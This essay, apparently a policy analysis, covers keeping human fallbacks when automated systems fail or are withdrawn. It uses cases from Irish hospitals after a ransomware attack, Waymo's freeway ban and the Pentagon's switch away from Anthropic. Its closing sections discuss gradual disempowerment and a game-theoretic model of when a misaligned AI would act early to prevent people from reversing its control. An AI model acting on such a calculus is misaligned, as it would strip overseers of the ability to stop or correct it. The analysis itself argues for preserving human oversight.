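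The Irish government refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million, but on 20 May the attackers posted a link to the decryption key anyway. A contractor confirmed the next day that the key worked. PwC thinks that without it, recovery would probably have taken much longer and the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Even with the key, only about half the applications were running again by 14 June. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, the HSE had recovered all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

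The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the HSE's spending on the attack in 2021 at €51 million. That figure excludes the independently run "voluntary" hospitals and the staff time spent keeping paper records and later typing them up. The HSE also estimated that it would need almost €657 million over seven years to improve its security. Much of that would pay for work the HSE had put off for years, so counting it as damage from the attack would be misleading. Nobody has established how much harm patients suffered, partly because the records were incomplete and the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting care at the same time.

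### Radiotherapy and chemotherapy

Radiotherapy stopped completely in all five public centres because the machines that deliver the radiation need a plan downloaded from a computer system, and nobody can replace that plan with a handwritten one. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that 513 patients had their treatment interrupted.

At first the centres could not identify these patients. The HSE asked them through the national media to phone, and staff asked callers how many sessions they had already had. Staff also searched confidential waste bins for notes. Private centres, whose systems the attack had not affected, took the most urgent patients under an agreement the HSE had made four months earlier for Covid-19 surges. These patients first needed new scans and treatment plans.

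All five public centres were treating patients again by 30 May, but in June they were still at half capacity. Prolonging a course of treatment worsens the outcome for some cancers, such as those of the head and neck, so these patients can tolerate only a short outage. The Dublin centres resumed treating their highest-priority patients within one to three working days. In Cork, the median gap for such patients was six days. Staff then treated patients six days a week to make up for the missed sessions.

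Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally. This contrast is more informative than the one between Ireland and Ukraine, since both treatments were in the same health service and faced the same attack. It doesn't prove that chemotherapy should stay on paper, though. PwC also found that services with paper records were arguably best placed to keep going, but took this as a sign of how much modernisation the health service still needed. Simpler measures can give hospitals some of the protection of paper. Flavin and colleagues recommend keeping details of current patients on a separate computer, and some staff began keeping printed charts after the attack.

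### Tools, experience and rehearsal

Most of the physical equipment survived in both countries. Ukraine still had its breakers, and Irish laboratories still had their analysers, since PwC found no evidence that the attackers had compromised medical devices directly. But the hospitals had lost the information they needed to use their equipment. A blood result is useless unless staff know whose blood it is, whereas a breaker only has to be open or closed. The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a similar case in France, where a hospital cancelled operations because it could no longer trace which instruments had been sterilised.

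The Irish staff also had less experience of working by hand. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) is based on focus groups with 36 health workers, held a few months after the attack. Many staff had only ever worked with computers and had to learn from more experienced colleagues how to keep paper records. That worked in 2021 because those colleagues had not yet retired.

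Neither the power companies nor the HSE had rehearsed for an attack like this, although Ukraine's frequent power cuts had given its crews regular practice. In Ireland, the laboratories at Cork University Hospital came closest to having such practice. *Dealing with digital paralysis* (Keogh and colleagues, 2024), a study of the hospital's cancer centre, reports that only the laboratories had contingency plans, because their computers had failed before. In one such failure, staff went back to a manual process and worked longer hours, according to The Irish Times' *System failure in HSE South servers affecting five hospitals*.

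Despite their experience and planning, these laboratories could handle 90 percent fewer samples in haematology, which studies blood cells, and 75 percent fewer in biochemistry.

### The throughput limit

The Cork laboratories normally analysed about 3,000 haematology samples and 3,000 biochemistry samples a day. After the attack, haematology fell short by 2,700 samples a day and biochemistry by 2,250. Staff still knew how to test blood, but they could not label, record and report thousands of samples by hand. A first blood result for an emergency patient with chest pain took ten hours instead of two, according to Echo Live's *Ten hours for blood results*.

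This is the *throughput limit*: people may know how to do the work but be too few for the volume that automation made possible. The share of normal work they can do is

(number of staff × items each can handle by hand) / normal volume.

Suppose 20 people in a hospital laboratory each process 30 samples a day by hand, or 600 in total. After the laboratory automates, testing becomes cheaper, doctors order more tests, and ten people handle 3,000 samples a day. If the automation fails, those ten people can process only 300 samples a day by hand, or 10 percent of the normal volume, even if they have lost none of their skill. Bringing back the ten people who left would raise this only to 20 percent. Processing all 3,000 samples by hand would take 100 people, five times as many as the laboratory had before it automated.

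Any loss of skill makes the shortfall worse. If the ten remaining people work at half their old speed, they process only 150 samples, or 5 percent. Retraining them would only bring the laboratory back to 10 percent.

The Ukrainian crews had much less work per person. They had to visit about 50 substations, and a breaker needed no further work once they had closed it, whereas a laboratory has another 3,000 samples to process each day.

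Overtime helps only briefly. If the ten people in the example worked 16 hours a day instead of eight, they could process 600 samples a day until they were exhausted. Some Irish staff worked days of 16 hours or more. Kevin O'Boyle, then chair of the laboratory scientists' association, said in Medical Independent's *Cyberattack could lead to burnout of lab staff* (2021) that his colleagues could keep going for "a week or two". Moving more staff to night shifts also left fewer for the day.

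The other response is to do less work. Two days after the attack, the HSE's chief clinical officer warned family doctors that laboratories might be working at only 10 percent of capacity and asked them to send only urgent samples, the Medical Independent reported. If a tenth of samples are urgent and doctors identify them correctly, a laboratory at 10 percent of capacity can still test them all. A fallback plan should therefore specify which work comes first and who decides.

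A bank could ration its payment checks in the same way. If it handles two million payments a day and has 40 reserve analysts, they can check only one payment in 500. It could have them check the largest payments, but criminals who learned of this would send smaller ones.

Postponed work also has to be done later. If the HSE saw only 40 percent of its usual 14,000 outpatients a day, it postponed 8,400 appointments a day, or 42,000 over a five-day week. If it could then see 10 percent more patients than usual, or an extra 1,400 a day, clearing one week's backlog would take 30 working days. In Cork, clearing the backlogs in reporting and data storage took until about seven months after the attack.

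### AI failures and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals now use AI for some of the work that produces these volumes, but there is little systematic evidence of what happens when it fails. To fill this gap, the American patient-safety organisation ECRI expanded its problem-reporting network in August 2026 to collect and investigate AI errors and malfunctions in patient care (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

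Deliberate withdrawals of AI tools are easier to document. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes American health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic, a large supplier of medical-record software, had made redundant. They include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and, at Renown Health, AI cameras meant to help with patient falls.

These withdrawals were much easier to handle than the Irish shutdown, because the hospitals chose to drop the tools and a tool that patients ignore leaves little work for staff to take over. Losing an AI that sorts thousands of scans a day would be harder. To learn from such a failure, hospitals would need to record how many scans staff read each day without the AI, how long urgent patients waited, and what went wrong with the software.

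## Withdrawing an AI service that has a substitute

An AI service is much easier to withdraw when a substitute is already doing the same work. A passenger who loses a driverless taxi can call one with a driver, but when Ireland's hospital laboratories lost their computers, they could not have found enough people to test thousands of blood samples a day by hand. A substitute was already in use in two cases in 2026, when California barred driverless cars from its freeways and the US Defense Department replaced the company that supplied AI for its classified systems.

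### California's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. It began carrying the public on freeways in late 2025, and by November 2026 it did so in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides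 in all five areas where it offered them.

This was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled its software in June, updated it, and gradually brought the rides back from late July. The department imposed the November ban because cars were still entering construction zones despite those corrections. It gave no date for lifting the ban, which depends on Waymo showing that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said that the November incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

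Most passengers lost little from the freeway ban. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Former freeway passengers could take a slower Waymo on local roads or switch to a human driver, though nobody has published figures on which they chose. Local routes are longer, so they cost more, and Waymo's rides were already more expensive on average than Uber or Lyft rides with human drivers, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Switching to a human driver could therefore save money. The ban mattered most for long trips, such as those down the San Francisco Peninsula, which could take more than an hour on local roads. Focal News' *California DMV Suspends Waymo Freeway Service, Citing 'Imminent Hazard'* (2026) reports that it also blocked trips to San Francisco's airport.

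### The cost in injuries

Waymo reports that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. Over 271 million miles up to June 2026, that comes to 841 fewer injury crashes. If the figure holds, withdrawing the whole service would cause more injuries.

The total that Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March was a little over 220 million miles, so the cars drove about 50 million miles in the next three months, or 3.9 million a week. If average human drivers had covered the same distance, the expected number of extra injury crashes per week would have been

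(3.77 − 0.67) × 3.9 ≈ 12.

Fewer than one of these would have involved a serious injury or a death.

The true number of additional crashes could be lower. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, compared 50 million Waymo miles with human driving and found a 68 percent lower crash rate, as reported in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In San Francisco the difference was only 35 percent, though inconsistent police reporting might explain that, according to Streetsblog SF (2026). The institute's figures cover crashes in general, so they can't directly replace Waymo's figure for injuries. But if Waymo prevented only 35 percent of injury crashes, withdrawing it would lead to about five more of them a week instead of twelve.

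Waymo's comparison also uses the average for all drivers, including drunk ones, and a taxi driver might be better or worse than that. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not apply to the cars now on the road.

The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so none of this measures how the freeway ban affects safety. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Freeways are also safer than surface streets for human drivers. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, estimate in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that human drivers have between 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. A driverless car that never crashed could therefore prevent at most 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix, while Waymo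 reports preventing about 1.4 per million miles on the city's surface streets.

Passengers who stay with Waymo on local roads also keep most of the safety benefit. In Phoenix, its cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million street miles. If a street route is a quarter longer than the freeway route, they would have 0.70 injury crashes for every million freeway miles replaced, the same as the human rate on the freeway. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from separate analyses that may treat unreported crashes differently, but it suggests that the ban caused few additional injuries, if any. The ban also removed a danger to road crews that was missing from crash statistics because no car had yet hit anyone in those construction zones.

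### Why human drivers could take over

In the places and period that the insurance institute studied, people drove 222 billion miles, more than 4,000 times as far as Waymo's cars, so taking over all of Waymo's trips would have added about 0.02 percent to their driving. These drivers practise every day, they already have cars, and a passenger can reach one through an app within minutes. They also don't share the fault that led to the ban. A person may drive into a construction zone by mistake, but a flaw in one company's software can cause every car in its fleet to make the same kind of mistake.

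The supply of drivers made it easier for the regulator to act. When the first repair failed, officials could ban the cars again without worrying about how people would get to work.

This would change if driverless cars came to do much of the driving. Suppose they covered 40 percent of a city's miles and a regulator had to withdraw all of them. Human drivers would have to drive two thirds more to make up the difference. Many residents might not own a car by then, and some might never have learned to drive. The fallback would have shrunk a little each time a taxi driver retired or a teenager skipped driving lessons, without anyone deciding to give it up.

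### The Pentagon replaces Anthropic

The US Defense Department used models from the AI company Anthropic on its classified systems, including Maven, a military data system from the software company Palantir. Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". When talks broke down in early 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began moving its work to other suppliers. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

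Replacing the service took about seven months, if the department kept to the schedule it gave in September. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that in April generals were calling small AI companies in which they had suddenly taken an interest. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

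Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever supplied it. But he was defending a decision that was before the courts, and he gave no figures for errors, costs or lost time.

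Another official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. A substitute model can be just as capable and still be much less useful if it isn't connected to the systems staff use.

The department had two advantages that other customers may lack. Several American companies already had comparable models and were willing to sell them. The department also set its own timetable, so it could move one system at a time, and it still had some work on the old models in September. The seven-month recovery did little visible damage because the old service overlapped with the new one. If Anthropic had cut off access on the first day, any work that depended on its models would have stopped or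 gone back to people until a replacement was ready.

### The proposal for "AI latency" in Europe

European governments could face that harder version, because an American export restriction might cut off several suppliers at once. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes that Europe prepare by building "AI latency", the ability to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. The proposal is based on Japan's nuclear capacity.

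They reject full independence, which they say would take a decade and $300 billion. They also reject adopting foreign AI as fast as possible and building nothing, which would leave Europe without a fallback. They want a smaller coalition to start because they expect agreement among all European countries to take too long. Each member would need a national base of expertise, such as the AI company Mistral in France or an enlarged AI Security Institute in Britain.

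The plan has five elements:

1. A flagship programme, based in a permanent lab, would adapt *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. It would also practise *distillation*, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
2. Members would invest in important datasets and in shared computing power on their own soil.
3. They would develop people who can do every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing safety.
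4. Their governments would buy some open-source systems and routinely switch between suppliers, so that staff know how to do it in an emergency.
5. They would agree in advance what counts as a crisis and what happens then, in an equivalent of Article 5, the NATO clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme already does something like the first element. It builds on open-weight models such as Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen without trying to compete with the leading labs.

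The fourth element is probably the most valuable. An office that changes models every year will discover, while the old model is still available, which of its programs work with only one supplier. The makers of Fogbank needed their pilot plant for the same reason. In peacetime, the engineers could also adapt models for hospitals or small companies, which would cover part of the reserve's cost.

The cost argument is less convincing. The $300 billion is an estimate for a complete European "digital stack", which covers far more than AI models. Ward-Jackson and McBride's comparison shows that full independence is expensive, but they don't give a price for latency, so readers can't tell how much cheaper it would be.

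### How good the fallback would be

Ward-Jackson and McBride accept that the fallback would be worse than the best models, but they don't estimate by how much. The gap would depend on how far open-weight models lagged behind when access ended, how long engineers took to adapt one, and how long the crisis lasted. If the best open-weight model were six months behind and took two months to adapt, it would be eight months behind when it entered service. If Europe then used it for a year without improving it, the gap would grow to 20 months.

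Whether this lag matters depends on the job. A model eight months behind is about as good as the one a ministry was using eight months earlier, which may be adequate for summarising case files. Relying on it to defend a network against attackers who have the newest models could be dangerous.

The proposal also allows for building a large model from scratch, which is a much slower fallback. Even adapting an existing model could take longer than the two months in the example. The Pentagon could choose among leading models immediately and still needed about seven months, which suggests that testing and installation may take longer than obtaining a model.

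Europe would keep any open-weight model it had already downloaded, since a foreign developer can't take back a copy, but it could not count on getting newer ones. SEA-LION's base models came from an American company and a Chinese one, and either could stop publishing its models. Europe would also have to distill any closed model before the crisis, because afterwards it could no longer use the larger model to train a smaller one.

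### Whether there would be enough computing power

A good model is of little use without enough chips to run it. If public services in the coalition needed 10,000 chips at busy times and the shared centres had 2,000, the fallback could do only a fifth of the work. Irish laboratories ran into the same kind of throughput limit because they had too few people. Governments would have to decide beforehand whether hospitals, tax offices or the armed forces came first.

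The proposal calls for shared computing power but does not specify how much. It stresses that the investments would not be "idle reserves". That makes them easier to justify, but chips that companies and researchers use every day would be in use when an emergency began. The coalition would need contracts that let it interrupt other users, and it would have to practise doing so.

Locating a data centre in Europe doesn't alone guarantee control of it either, because an American company may operate it. The most advanced AI chips mostly come from American designers, so export restrictions that cut off models might also cut off new chips and repairs. Chips that Europeans owned and operated would keep working, so the coalition would have to buy enough of them before the crisis.

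### Who would declare the emergency

Ward-Jackson and McBride warn that Europe would be paralysed in a crisis if it had not agreed on a trigger. Their examples of triggers are sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, and disruption to the connections through which critical sectors use AI. They do not say which institution would decide whether one of these had happened.

An export ban is easy to identify because it has a date and a text. It is harder to tell when regulations that diverge over years have become an emergency, and a lost connection may be an ordinary fault that the supplier will fix within hours. Members would also have different interests. A government whose own suppliers were still working might prefer to wait, especially if it feared that declaring an emergency would provoke wider restrictions. Even NATO's Article 5 leaves each ally to decide what action it considers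 necessary.

A numerical trigger would help. For example, members could agree that the shared centres must make room for emergency work once a quarter of a country's hospitals have been without their AI for 48 hours. They could also let each government switch its own offices to the fallback at any time. Members would then need to decide together only on the expensive steps, such as interrupting other users of the shared chips or training a large new model.

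The proposal could also deter foreign governments from cutting off AI to force a concession, since they would gain less if Europe could replace the service in two weeks rather than a year. As with the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly, the deterrent effect depends on what the other side believes. A public exercise in which several ministries ran on the fallback for a week would be more persuasive than a strategy paper.

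### Faults that the substitute shares

Replacing one AI with another protects an organisation against the loss of a supplier, but it does not help if the replacement has the same fault. If California had replaced Waymo's cars with another company's driverless cars that also failed to recognise construction zones, road crews would have been no safer.

Two models can share a fault because their developers used similar data or training methods, or started from the same open-weight model. A model trained to imitate another, which is called distillation, may also copy its mistakes. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2 percent chance per year of a fault serious enough to force its withdrawal. If the faults are independent, the chance that both suppliers fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a cause they share, the chance is about 1 percent,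 or 25 times as high.

Michael's plan to use several models protects the Pentagon if one supplier falls behind or refuses its terms, but it offers less protection against a trick that fools all of them. An organisation can check for shared weaknesses by giving its main model and its fallback the same difficult cases and counting how often both make the same error. For work where they often do, it needs a different kind of fallback, such as older software or people who can do the job.

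## Handing decisions to advanced AI and the risk in keeping a way back

California could ban driverless taxis from its freeways because human drivers were already on the road, and the Pentagon could drop one AI company because others wanted the Pentagon's business. A government that had handed its main decisions to AI would have no such substitute. Some writers on advanced AI worry that whole economies, armed forces and states could come to run without people. People might then lose both the skill to do the work and the power to insist on taking it back.

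### Gradual disempowerment

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control to AI even if no AI tries to seize power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. A general strike, for example, can paralyse a country that runs on human labour but would barely slow one that runs on AI.

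People could lose influence over culture and politics too, as AI produces more of what they read and watch and does more of the work of government. Losses in one area would deepen losses in the others, because economic power shapes both culture and political decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could be effectively irreversible. They also doubt that *alignment* (making an AI system pursue what its designers intend) would be enough to prevent them, because each system could do what its owner wanted while institutions as a whole stopped serving human interests.

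When a hospital or an airline delegates too much, patients or passengers can complain and regulators can step in. Gradual disempowerment would weaken these people and regulators too. But delegation doesn't have to end this way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A reserve of human ability is one replacement option.

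### Objections from ownership and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. A small number of people would probably become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. Only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states, and if alignment worked, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger and help them cooperate. The notes rate the disempowerment of everyone, even with alignment solved, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

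This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is less reassuring for ordinary citizens, who could not demand that decisions return to people in either case. People don't learn to run a ministry, or to judge whether an AI is running it well, by owning shares.

The notes also suggest that people can deal with these problems as they appear, since the process is slow and AI could help. That works only if people notice the problems while they can still respond. In a scenario later in the same notes, they might not notice. About twenty AI companies compete, and most people choose flattering systems that play down long-term risks. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they lose influence.

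In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat people as passive, although workers have resisted new technology before. Textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge rather than decline uniformly, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and China's ruling party controls how companies deploy AI.

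Resistance can delay delegation, though Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Resistance doesn't restore an ability that people have already lost. Differences between countries may matter more for reversing delegation. If one country still had tax inspectors who worked without AI, they could train inspectors in another country, much as Ireland's older health workers taught their colleagues to keep paper records.

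### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

By 2026, some researchers were asking when, as well as whether, people should hand large decisions to AI. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a *trust-handoff*, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on them not to. In a *decision-handoff*, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs them. A programmer who lets an AI write code without being able to spot a hidden security flaw has made a trust-handoff. If the programmer also accepts whatever design the AI proposes, they have made a decision-handoff too.

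Kokotajlo compares a decision-handoff to a child king relying on a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would study the vizier. The king could take the decisions back at any time, but he would have no experience of governing.

Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, expects powerful people to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. AI systems might be able to seize power while officials still insisted on approving routine choices that the AI would make better. A commenter on the post found the idea of handing over trust unclear, because a company's employees could destroy the company if they all agreed to, yet nobody says its shareholders have handed over trust. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight people have and how many independent systems check one another.

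Those questions are easier to answer, but the distinction is still useful for planning a reserve. To take back decisions, a government needs people who can make them, while taking back trust requires people or independent systems that can detect a betrayal and stop it. An experienced finance ministry might be able to take back decisions without knowing how to detect or stop a betrayal.

Others want the handoff to happen. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay by a pseudonymous blogger, argues that AI could eventually make most high-stakes decisions better than people because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Before that, the systems should meet six conditions:

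- strong evidence that they are not scheming against people
- skill at moral philosophy
- willingness to revise their values
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

The list doesn't require that people remain able to take the decisions back. That omission matters because people couldn't be certain that the first condition would hold. They would have to judge it from tests they ran before the handoff gave the AI more power.

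### Why an AI might hand decisions back

An AI might also return decisions to people without being asked. One that served them well could conclude that the handoff had been a mistake, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the emergency that justified it was less serious than they had thought. It could finish a limited task, such as negotiating an end to an arms race, and leave the next stage to people. It might also hand back decisions if it found that it could go no further without becoming more capable, and that nobody could make the more capable version trustworthy. A misaligned AI might be honest enough to report its misalignment and step aside, though it would be unwise to plan on that.

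In the third case, decisions would return to people because they had become too hard for the AI to make safely. Airline pilots face a small version of this when an autopilot disconnects because its airspeed readings no longer make sense. A cabinet that had approved AI-written budgets for ten years might suddenly have to write one itself during a financial crisis.

Keeping the cabinet and the finance ministry would not be enough to preserve the ability to write a budget without AI, because reviewing proposals is a different skill from writing them. Reviewers don't have to generate options, rank them, choose under pressure or carry out the choice. Their comments may sound competent long after they have become unable to produce the plan themselves. One remedy is for officials to draft part of the budget each year without AI, from the first forecast to the final figures, and then compare it with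 the AI's version.

### War at machine speed

Practice can't help where people are too slow. In 2023 the US deputy defence secretary said that a human is always responsible for the use of force. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human control over force will become an illusion in a high-intensity war. In their account, sensors and drones create the need for decisions faster than officers can make them, and each delay leaves the next decision more out of date. Officers then improvise to clear the backlog, and in effect let the machine decide. They approve recommendations in bundles, accept them with little scrutiny, or change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them.

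Israeli intelligence officers have described using Lavender, an AI system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. One said that another 36,000 targets were always waiting. Another said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". At that rate, one officer could approve 36,000 targets in 200 hours. At ten minutes per target, the work would take 6,000 hours, or 25 eight-hour days for a team of 30.

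These accounts show that people can review targets less carefully when there are many to approve. They are weaker evidence that speed makes human control impossible, because Israel was not fighting an automated army and could have approved fewer targets or assigned more reviewers. Hill and Gerras are mostly concerned with a future war in which both sides automate. In such a war, a force that returned to human targeting mid-battle might lose within minutes, so officers on standby would be no use as a fallback.

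People could still keep making the slower decisions, such as whether to start a war, where autonomous weapons may operate and when to stop fighting. They could also rehearse returning forces to human command. Neither would let people take over targeting. To keep that possibility, armed forces have to avoid depending on machine speed, which a country can hardly do if its rivals don't.

### Building the capacity to regulate before deciding to

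Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but to start building the ability to regulate it well. They make four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or which benefits and risks it will bring.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
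4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

The fourth assumption is the main reason for the proposal. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing, arrange to get information from companies and write flexible legal powers. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it may have to act before any of this is ready, but detailed rules written now would probably regulate the wrong things. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American home-taping law that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

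The proposal is a form of hedging, since it pays for an option without committing anyone to use it. It is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but a slightly better-informed regulator might not be, so each programme still needs its own estimate.

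Readers raised two practical objections when Bullock (2026) summarised the idea for the newsletter AI Frontiers. One doubted that governments would know when to use the option, because much of the harm may come from small errors that nobody sues over, such as an AI ranking one applicant 47th instead of 12th or pricing one loan 0.4 percent too high. Another pointed to a US Supreme Court ruling in June that the Federal Trade Commission, which handles much of the country's technology regulation, is not independent of the president. This reader doubted that an agency in that position could keep expert staff.

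The proposal would also leave a large gap in any plan for reversal. A regulator might discover that an AI was wrongly refusing disability benefits and have the legal power to switch it off, but claimants would still need somebody to assess their cases the next morning. Reversal therefore requires the benefits office to keep its caseworkers, in addition to the regulatory capacity to detect the problem and stop the AI.

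### Who might act against a reserve

Iran's enemies attacked while it was vulnerable, before it had a usable weapon. An ordinary reserve doesn't threaten anyone the way a weapon does, but someone might still lose if a society used it. Those most likely to lose are a rival state, a firm that sells the AI, and an AI with aims of its own.

A rival state would usually welcome another country slowing down, so it has little reason to destroy that country's means of doing so. It would have a reason if it were planning an attack, or if it supplied the AI and wanted the option of threatening to cut off access. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 also tried to prevent recovery, so a planner should expect a serious attacker to target the fallback too. But there is no sign that Ukraine's ability to operate breakers by hand provoked the attack.

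The more plausible cause of a preventive war is the AI itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers rivals who fear that the United States will use advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over them, and who might attack first to prevent it. If they were sure the United States would do this, it would find it very hard to reassure them. If they were uncertain, credible promises of restraint might keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a war. A reserve could make such promises more believable, since a country can pause its AI more safely if its hospitals and ministries can manage without it.

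A country that paused alone could still fall behind its rivals, so without some agreement on joint regulation, it might pay for a reserve and then be afraid to use it. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the US government realises that it has no control over AI development while the race continues, and agrees on joint regulation with China.

A firm that profits from dependence on AI could deepen it without attacking anything, by offering a discount to customers who close their old systems or by making data hard to export. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies and employees whose incomes depend on AI and who use their money and political influence to protect it. The bloc could succeed only if its members gained more from dependence than from selling alternatives. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, rival AI companies wanted the work, so at least part of the industry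 profited from the switch, but those companies had no interest in returning the work to people. Jedlička's bloc is a possibility drawn from the history of technology, and everyday commercial pressure to stop paying for unused systems may do more damage than any campaign.

### An AI with a reason to act early

The argument about AI systems is the most speculative and the closest to the nuclear case. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard theory of war to conflict between humans and AI. Two sides can usually both gain from a bargain that avoids a damaging fight, but if one side is growing stronger, the other can't trust it to keep the bargain later. People who expect an AI to become too powerful to control therefore have a reason to stop it now, and an AI that expects to be stopped has a reason to act first.

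A simple model with made-up numbers shows how a reserve affects this. Suppose an AI's aims conflict with people's, and it scores 100 if it carries on and 0 if people stop it. If it waits, people later stop it with probability p, so waiting is worth 100(1 − p). If it acts now to make reversal impossible, it succeeds with probability s and people stop it if it fails, so acting is worth 100s. It does better by acting when

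s > 1 − p.

A reserve raises p, because people who can manage without the AI are more willing to stop it. Once the reserve works, it also lowers s, because an AI can't easily coerce people who don't need it.

| | Chance people stop it later (p) | Success chance needed to act (1 − p) | Actual success chance (s) | AI's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 5% | 95% | 75% | Wait |
| Reserve announced but not ready | 30% | 70% | 75% | Act |
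| Reserve ready | 30% | 70% | 40% | Wait |

The dangerous period is when the AI expects a reserve that doesn't work yet. The first row is peaceful too, but only because people have almost lost the ability to stop the AI. If its aims turned out to be harmful, they would have no remedy. It is therefore better to build the reserve early, while any AI is too weak for s to be high. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes that agreements between people and AI are most likely to hold if people make them while they still have leverage.

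The result also depends on how people treat an AI that lets them take over. Suppose an AI that waited and was then stopped could continue with other work and scored 50, while an AI that tried and failed to prevent reversal still scored 0. Waiting in the middle row would then be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50, or 85. The AI would need an 85 percent chance of success to justify trying to prevent reversal, and its chance is only 75 percent. A well-aligned AI would want people to be able to take the work back, so it would lose nothing if they did and would have no motive to interfere at any value of p.

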